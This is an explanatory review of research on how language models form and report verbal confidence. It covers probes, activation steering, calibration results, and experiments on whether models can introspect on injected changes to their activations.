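A linear probe is a formula that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

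Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. Researchers typically average the activations from high-confidence replies, subtract the average from low-confidence replies, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}})$$

Here $h$ stands for the original activations and $\alpha$ for the strength of the steering. A negative $\alpha$ should lower the model's confidence.

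### When does the model form its confidence?

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might form an assessment while answering and report it later. If it forms the assessment while answering, the wording of a later request can change how the model reports the assessment, but not the assessment itself.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested the two accounts on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The request comes after the line break, so it can't affect the activations there. If steering those activations changes the grade, the model had probably assessed its answer before it was asked to.

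| Position in the prompt | Did steering change the grade? |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No |
| First token of the answer | No |
| Last token of the answer | Yes |
| Line break after the answer | Yes, most at layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | No |
| Earlier "Confidence" colon, inside the instructions | No |
| Final colon, just before the grade | Yes, most at layers 30–35 |

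The pattern is consistent with the model forming its assessment as the answer ends and moving it to the final colon in later layers. In another test, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. This lowered the grade, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

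The early assessment is probably not the only source of the number. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer, only about 10% of grades changed, no more than in a control test. They conclude that the model doesn't compute its confidence at that point. But the request has more than a hundred tokens, which could attend to the answer and pass information on. When the researchers blocked attention to the answer from every later token, 70% of grades changed. When they exempted only the line break, 40% changed, so some of the information seems to pass through other tokens. The prompt also began with a statement that the model would see one of its own earlier answers, which may have led it to expect an evaluation.

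Stated confidence reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Some of the information is about the particular answer, not just the difficulty of the topic. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared two probes, one for whether the model would accept its own answer when checking it and one for how reliably it could recall the fact. The probes' directions had almost nothing in common. Adding the first probe to other measures, including stated confidence, raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting which answers the model would later change.

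Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, swapping activations at the line break changed the grade, but replacing them with an average did not. The model could probably recover the missing information from its written reasoning, which also contained information about confidence, especially near the end. They didn't test whether an instruction to sound cautious changes the model's assessment or only what it reports.

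### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's stated confidence often doesn't follow its accuracy, though it should do so fairly closely if the model assesses its answers. Miao and Ungar looked for the reason in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. On new questions, the probes for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

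The cosine similarity between the directions of the confidence and accuracy probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Moving the activations along the confidence direction therefore barely changes the accuracy probe's estimate. So a model could become more confident without any change in its internal estimate of whether it will be right.

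Two quantities can be related even if their directions are at right angles, because activations along both may rise and fall together from question to question. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity, which were about as far apart as random groups. But when they calculated the directions by subtracting averages, as in steering, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute the drop to reasoning interfering with confidence, but the prompt asked the model to give the rating before writing any reasoning.

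The separation may also depend on when the model gives its rating. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model about an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar asked how likely it was to solve a problem it had not yet attempted. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated after answering than before. The improvement was mostly modest and was largest in mathematics, so timing alone probably doesn't explain why stated confidence and accuracy diverge.

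Miao and Ungar also used directions from base models to steer the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows average stated confidence under the strongest negative and positive steering.

| Instruction-tuned model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |

The confidence direction therefore remains after tuning, even though tuning often raises the reported numbers. Llama's average was still 85.8% at a third of the full downward strength, but dropped abruptly to 39.2% at two thirds.

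Other studies have found signs that models default to high confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* traced much of tuned models' overconfidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Altering just ten of them greatly improved calibration. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B expresses doubt in words. The model seemed to be assertive by default, with particular internal features overriding this when it was uncertain. A strong default could explain why some small models give nearly every answer the same high number.

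### Matching the report to the internal estimate

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the confidence a model reports. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and a recalibration map adjusted the estimate. They then looked up how much steering would, on average, make the model report the adjusted estimate, and applied that amount while the model rated its confidence. On mathematics problems, they compared the results with the model's ordinary stated confidence and with SteerConf, which combines replies to five prompts.

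| Model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, matched to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Matching reduced ECE by a factor of about 4 in Llama, 11 in Mistral and 3 in Qwen. SteerConf improved calibration in Mistral and Qwen but made it much worse in Llama, so the same prompting method can have opposite effects on models of similar size.

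The improvement comes mainly from the probe and the labelled answers used to fit it. An operator with access to the activations could use the probe's estimate directly, without changing the model's stated number. The study doesn't compare its method with a recalibration map fitted on stated confidence, which would need the same kind of labelled data but no access to the model's internals. Each figure averages 50 ratings per question, which is more than would be practical for most systems.

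*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe had lower calibration error and better discrimination than stated confidence in two reasoning models, one Qwen and one Ministral. The researchers trained the probe only on trivia, but it stayed calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were miscalibrated.

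Probes have a narrower advantage over other measures. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared probes with P(True) and with a measure of how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. The probes did better on questions built around common misconceptions but tied with the other measures on ordinary questions. Access to a model's internals therefore helps most when its output gives little sign of its errors.

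### Commitment or correctness?

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance that an answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when they steered it towards higher confidence, and more when they steered it towards lower confidence. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after they controlled for token probabilities. Yet it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

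In June 2026, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this difference more closely. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The study calculated

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

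which is positive if confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence scale, the average was 0.16. For token probabilities it was close to zero. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, so this result isn't limited to small open models. Reasoning models showed the same pattern as the others.

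A positive difference can arise even when stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a calibrated model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, and commits to exactly the answers at 80% or above. Its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 60% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, and the difference is 0.33.

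Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models run without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance level (median AUROC 0.49). If token probabilities capture the model's evidence about the answer, the calibrated example should have no remainder that predicts the decision but not correctness.

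This shows that stated confidence partly reflects something that is related to committing to an answer but doesn't help identify right answers. It could be a general willingness to stand by an answer, as Kumaran proposes. It could also be a mistaken belief that an answer is right, which would raise both the rating and the chance of committing. The experiment doesn't clearly distinguish between the two.

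Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before the prompt offered the option to abstain. One probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Part of the gap between these scores is unavoidable, because activations can contain everything that determines the model's decision but not facts that the model never learned. Steering along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

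A stated confidence of 90% is therefore better evidence that a model will keep its answer than that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Recalibration can correct the percentage, but it can't add information about which answers are right. In the models without written reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons, so which measure is better depends on the model.

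### How internal signals differ between models

Even before a model reports a number, the information available about its errors can vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured this with token-probability confidence in four models, using signal detection theory and a measure of information:

$$\text{information share} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

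The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A share of 0 means it removes none, and 1 means it removes all of it.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information share, TriviaQA | Information share, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
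| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the share was twice as high for base Llama as for Gemma. This matters when an operator accepts only the more confident half of the answers. Tuned Llama's accuracy then rises from 58.4% to 82.8%, overtaking Gemma's, which rises from 62.7% to 80.1%. The ranking also depends on the questions, since Gemma has the lowest share on TriviaQA but Mistral has the lowest on Natural Questions.

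The figures come from a corrected version of the study, published in July 2026. The original scoring program often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, which lowered the measured accuracy of wordier models most. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 percentage points and moved its information share from first place to third. The original finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence also disappeared. Some scoring errors remain, so small differences between models are unreliable.

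Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its errors that its output probabilities don't. Carmichael used a probe to estimate how badly the model had predicted each next token, then measured how much of the correlation remained after controlling for the model's highest token probability. On average, this control removed 60% of the correlation.

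The remaining signal was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models have the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. At 3 billion parameters, it was 0.263 in Qwen2.5 and 0.091 in Llama 3.2. Size doesn't explain these differences, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama had a strong signal of 0.286.

Carmichael also used Pythia, a series of research models trained in nearly the same way. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had a signal of about 0.10, while the other six ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. In one of the models with a weak signal, the signal fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even as the model got better at predicting text. This suggests that architecture affects the signal, but Mistral and Llama have different signals despite their similar shapes, so training must matter too.

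A model's confidence may still be useful even if its signal on this test is weak. Llama may score low because its output probabilities already contain most of what its activations reveal about errors. That would fit Cacioli's results, where a slightly older Llama had more informative token probabilities than Mistral. Carmichael's test also concerns the next token in a text, not whether a whole answer is right.

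### What this explains about differences between models

Two models can have equally good internal information but report different numbers, because the step that produces the number differs. For example, Miao and Ungar applied the same range of relative steering strengths to three base models on general-knowledge questions. Average confidence went from 19% to 88% in Llama and from 26% to 98% in Mistral, but only from 62% to 77% in Qwen. A prompt that changes this step could also have a large effect on one model and a small one on another.

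*Not One Belief* (2026) gives a similar example from conversations where the model receives a follow-up message about its answer. When a model stuck to a wrong answer after either of two kinds of message, an internal probe's reading rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Stated confidence was less consistent. Its average fell after all four main kinds of message in every test of Qwen2.5 7B, but no other model family showed this pattern.

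A model's willingness to commit to an answer may explain some of the remaining variation. On one set of exam questions, the models that Kumaran ran without written reasoning declined to answer between 6% and 83% of the time, while their accuracy ranged only from 29% to 49%. If stated confidence partly reflects this willingness, a more cautious model could report lower numbers without being better at recognising its errors.

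The activation evidence comes from open models of modest size, mostly with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers generally can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether the same directions exist there. None of these studies compared the quality of internal signals with the calibration of stated confidence across a large group of models. They offer plausible reasons why models differ, but researchers can't yet use them to predict which model will report its confidence most accurately.

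## Can models report on their own internal states, and does this differ between models?

Some language models can occasionally tell when researchers have altered their internal activity. How often they can depends on the model, its training and how researchers ask, and researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. A model's stated confidence points to introspection only if it contains information that an outsider couldn't get from the question and the answer.

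### Why good calibration doesn't prove introspection

Introspection requires privileged access, meaning the model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. A model can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 history questions and 25 of 50 chemistry questions right, and states 90% confidence for every history answer and 50% for every chemistry answer. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.74. Anyone who knew its record in the two subjects could assign the same confidence levels without looking inside the model.

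Poor calibration doesn't rule out introspection. A model that firmly holds a false belief could accurately report the strength of that belief and still be overconfident.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires "second-order computation" as well as privileged access. This means that the report comes from an internal representation of the model's own state, such as "this answer was a guess". They add this requirement because everything a model writes depends on its activations, including its judgement of whether a text is positive or negative, and nobody calls that judgement introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might be very accurate, but it would not represent anything about itself.

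### Predicting one's own behaviour

In early tests, models predicted their own behavior. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than the other models did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access. Those models are now outdated, and their ability to predict themselves came from special training. Singh and colleagues add that a model could succeed by simulating its response to the situation, without examining its own state.

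*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises a different objection, which Song and colleagues raised in 2025. Models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Song and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. In a second 2025 paper, they proposed a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model's way of learning about its internal states must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort. The history and chemistry example doesn't meet this definition, because looking up a subject's average takes almost no effort.

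Some tests based on activations have a similar weakness. In one set of studies, researchers sorted inputs into groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the groups from the input alone. In one test, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three groups described how strongly it believed the true answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%.

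### Concept injection in Claude models

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this weakness by changing a model's internal state and then asking the model about the change. This method, concept injection, is a form of steering. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the activations in a later conversation makes the model represent the concept even though the word isn't in the text.

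The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own reply.

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the nine released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 runs without an injection. The 20% figure is probably slightly high, because Lindsey chose the best layer and injection strength after trying many. Failures were often odd; in one run with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

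Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes. They did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. In another version, the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. The success rate was still 18%.

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activity when it isn't asked to introspect. He put a random word into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the word's concept into the activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The effect was again strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but it peaked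 at an earlier layer than in the main experiment, which suggests a different mechanism.

### Do some models lack the ability or only the willingness?

Among the other seven released Claude models, success at detecting injections was not strongly related to general capability. Some older models were reluctant to take part, so Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these gave many false alarms, but the helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3 reported injections significantly more often when there was one than when there was none. Base models also gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance.

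These results suggest that training affects both the ability to detect an injection and the willingness to report it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, separated the two more clearly in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), using open models. They injected 500 concepts into three versions of Gemma 3 27B. One version lacked the "refusal direction", a direction in the activations that makes a model decline requests.

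| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none | Reports it and names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The base model was willing to report injections but couldn't tell when there was one. The instruction-tuned model could tell, but usually said no.

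Removing the refusal direction may help only by lowering the model's threshold for reporting an injection. The d′ in the last row is about 1.8. This measures how well a subject distinguishes two conditions. A model with the same d′ but a threshold high enough that it reported only 10.8% of injections would give false alarms about 0.1% of the time, which is close to the instruction-tuned model's actual result. Both versions could therefore be equally sensitive and differ only in their thresholds. This calculation assumes normally distributed evidence with equal spread in both conditions.

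Models' ability to report on their own internal states seems to come from preference training. Macar and colleagues studied OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. They also trained some versions themselves, using pairs of replies in which one was preferred over the other.

| Training of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
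|---|---|
| Example conversations | −11.5 |
| Example conversations, then preference training | +9.8 |
| Preference training of the base model | +8.4 |
| Example conversations, then further training on preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Example conversations, then preference training with the pairs reversed | −21.8 |

A negative figure means the model reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. Training on good replies alone didn't help, so the comparison between a better and a worse reply seems to matter. The subject of the comparisons mattered less, since training on any one type of data gave the model some ability to detect injections.

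Macar and colleagues found components in Gemma that promote the answer "no" by default and become less active when a concept is injected. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, which supports the view that later training creates part of the ability. Adding one trained vector to the tuned model's activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, without any false alarms.

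### A push towards "yes" and misleading prompts

Critics have proposed simpler explanations for the positive results. An injection might just push a model towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured this push in small models as

$$\Delta = [\ell(\text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{No})]_{\text{injected}} - [\ell(\text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{No})]_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. The whole increase came from a general shift towards "yes" that did not depend on the concept. A stronger injection made the shift larger without making the models more sensitive to the concept.

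The evidence from larger models is mixed on this point. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet found in 2025 that injections pushed a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model towards "yes" about as much on questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the introspection question. But Godet found that the model detected injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. Lindsey found no such push on control questions in Opus 4.1. The explanation therefore works well for small models but probably doesn't account for every positive result.

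A model might also be able to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could often detect an injection but were much worse at naming the concept, and frequently made one up. If stated confidence worked the same way, a model might detect that something was wrong with an answer without being able to identify the problem.

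Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection from a misleading prompt. In some runs they injected a concept into the model's activations. In others they left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections with few false alarms in ordinary runs, much like Claude. But they also classified many misleading prompts as injections.

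Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third choice didn't solve the problem. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 usually chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices but failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported any change, so it did not reproduce Lindsey's result.

The experiment shows that these models can't reliably identify the source of an unusual state, but they may still have access to the state itself. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from. The models also had only two choices, and "injection" is an understandable answer from a model that has just been told it is obsessed with something. Concept injection still meets the requirement for privileged access, because the injected change is invisible in the text. The remaining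 dispute is whether detecting the change involves a representation of the model's own state.

### Eight open models at chance

In August 2026, Ferrara reported a broader negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on questions from 12 benchmarks, then asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. The alterations, such as setting activations to zero, introduced no concept for the models to name. In matched control runs, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything. The AUROC in the table measures how well a model's reports separate altered runs from their controls.

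| Model | Usable pairs of runs | AUROC | Unusable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10 | 0.500 | 83–88% |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 0.527 | 19–30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 0.500 | 0–2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 0.482 | 29–53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88 | 0.511 | 5–8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 86 | 0.500 | 4–8% |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 0.489 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | 0.417 | 79–88% |

None of the eight models reliably did better than chance. Their pooled d′ was zero, based on 508 pairs. A larger test of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 11,216 usable pairs, gave an AUROC of 0.5007. This is the study's most precise figure, but it covers only two models.

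Unusable replies make some results hard to interpret. The DeepSeek model often ran out of space while still reasoning, and Ferrara excluded a ninth model, Qwen3 14B, because only 5 of its 384 replies were usable. These failures were caused by the limit on reply length rather than by poor introspection. Unusable replies were also slightly more common in altered runs, so leaving them out can bias the comparison. In the larger test, counting them as reports of no change moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, but neither scoring rule showed an ability to detect the alterations.

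The models' internal states contained information about whether they had been altered. A linear probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from control runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. At later layers, it made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report such changes. In a test with new alterations, the copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 control runs. A model of this size can therefore learn to report a change, but this result is only weak evidence of what it could do before training.

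### A fixed answer with a varying confidence

The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B reported no change in all 190 usable runs, 94 altered and 96 unaltered, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 86% in the unaltered runs and 62% in the altered ones. Ferrara found that this confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647, even though the yes-or-no answer did not distinguish them at all. GLM-4 9B showed a similar but weaker effect (0.571), which Ferrara does not treat as independent confirmation.

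A percentage can thus contain information that a forced choice leaves out, as may have happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the keep-or-withdraw test. But the lower confidence may not be a report about the change, because disturbing a model's activations could affect any number it writes, even if the model doesn't detect the disturbance. Ferrara also selected this result as the strongest of eight without correcting for the number of comparisons.

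One of Ferrara's controls, which disturbed the activations in a random direction, complicates the conclusion that models can't detect changes. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 38.0% of these runs, compared with 6.7% for the intended alterations and 4.5% when nothing had changed. Phi-4 reported a change in 58.0% of the runs with a random disturbance and 29.5% of those with an intended alteration. Both models' answers therefore responded to some internal changes. Ferrara attributes this to general disruption, and a push towards "yes" could also explain it. The negative result is strongest for the particular alterations that Ferrara chose.

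### Testing self-knowledge through choices

Researchers can also infer self-knowledge from what a model does, without asking it to describe itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested 17 models from six developers using two games modelled on experiments with animals. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are well behind current systems.

In the Delegate Game, the aim is for a model and its teammate to get as many right answers as possible. The model can answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate, whose earlier results it has seen. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those on. Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in a separate test, controlling for visible clues such as each question's subject and length.

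Many models showed some self-knowledge by this measure, and newer ones generally showed more. But the highest correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which explains about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Correctness is a strict test, because a model's choices can accurately reflect its uncertainty even when its answer is wrong. When Ackerman instead compared choices with how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

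Habits from training also affected the choices. OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves, which may explain GPT-5's weak result. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough to beat both the score it got alone and its teammate's score, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

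The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from an earlier test, but not the answer it gave, and the prompt tells it that this answer was wrong. It should work out what it would normally say and choose something else. In a control version, the prompt says that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. Ackerman's score was

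$$\text{lift} = \frac{r_{\text{game}} - r_{\text{control}}}{1 - r_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $r$ is the share of answers that changed. For example, if a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, the lift is 0.5, half of what perfect self-prediction would give.

The best models reached about that level. Random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could explain many of the positive results. Ackerman could rule out all three on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These were not the models that did best in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether an answer will be right seems to be a different skill from knowing what the answer will be.

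Neither game fully establishes that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Ackerman controlled for the visible clues the study measured, but a model could have used others. Outside predictors can also sometimes match a model's self-knowledge.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models don't reliably report what they know, developers could train them to do so. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to estimate their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. Kadavath and colleagues had trained models on a similar task in 2022, but Yax and colleagues investigated what models learn from this training.

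Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The improvement is partly due to a change in measurement, because the first figure comes from numbers that the models wrote and the second from a probe that the researchers trained together with the model. The training also left the adapted copies of the model unable to answer questions, so the result is closer to a specialised predictor built from the model than to a model that describes itself.

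The trained estimates followed one of two things. On questions similar to the training data, they followed accuracy, which the study defines as the probability that the model gives to the right option. On other questions they followed output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01. An estimate that follows consistency would therefore be high for an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

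This happened often in Qwen3.5 9B. On medical topics left out of its training, its estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it overestimated its accuracy most on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or general science, the models' estimates went back to following consistency.

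Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, because consistency depends on how firmly the model favours an answer. Tracking accuracy is more like a third-person view, since anyone who studied the model's record could learn which topics it does well on. By that account, the accurate estimates near the training data need no privileged access. Tracking consistency probably does use internal information and works on new topics, but it can't reveal errors when the model firmly favours a wrong answer. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment to an answer more closely than it follows correctness.

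A model trained to predict its accuracy on one subject therefore can't be relied on to recognise its confident errors in another. The study didn't test large models, written-out reasoning or questions without answer options, so this limit may not apply to them.

### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

Size explains the pattern poorly, although it is the most obvious difference between the models. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and the best Claude results came from the largest models in Lindsey's study. But Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, and Singh and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B would seem much more introspective than Claude if its two-choice results were taken at face value. Macar and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction also increased detection in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so even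 fairly small models may have some ability they don't normally show.

The design of the test probably matters more. Lindsey injected meaningful concepts, searched for the best layer and explained the procedure to the model. Ferrara's eight-model comparison used alterations with no nameable meaning at a fixed layer. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, the model detected only 9 out of 100, even at four times the usual strength. Ferrara also tested other layers and components in three models and found nothing, so the choice of layer alone can't explain the difference.

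The prompt can greatly change how often a model detects injections. In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that Macar and colleagues describe, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections with an ordinary prompt and 39.9% with one that included accurate information about how introspection might work. Qwen2.5 7B's constant "no" in Ferrara's study could therefore result from either a trained tendency to deny or a lack of information. Repeating that study with the refusal direction removed would test this.

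Only Anthropic can alter the activations of its Claude models, which prevents a cleaner comparison with the open models. None of these studies ran the same test on both. Lindsey's experiments also ended before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they cover none of the current Claude models.

Detecting an injected concept also doesn't seem to make a model good at judging its own answers. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the two best models in Lindsey's experiments, but Ackerman describes its performance in the Delegate Game as underwhelming and found that its explanations for its choices often contradicted each other. It came eleventh out of 15 on *ConfidenceBench*, with a Brier score slightly worse than random guessing.

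## Does a threshold or correction fitted on one model hold for another?

A threshold or correction fitted on one model usually does not hold for another. It carries over only if both models are right equally often at the same stated confidence, and even models with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in this. An operator who changes models can normally keep the test questions and the fitting procedure, but has to collect the new model's answers and fit again.

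### What people reuse

| What is reused | What it assumes about the new model |
|---|---|
| A published error figure, such as an ECE | It has the same accuracy and the same confidence on the operator's own questions and prompt |
| A ranking of elicitation methods | The method that worked best for the old model also works best for this one |
| A prompt | It follows the format and uses the scale in the same way |
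| A threshold | Answers above the threshold are right as often as before |
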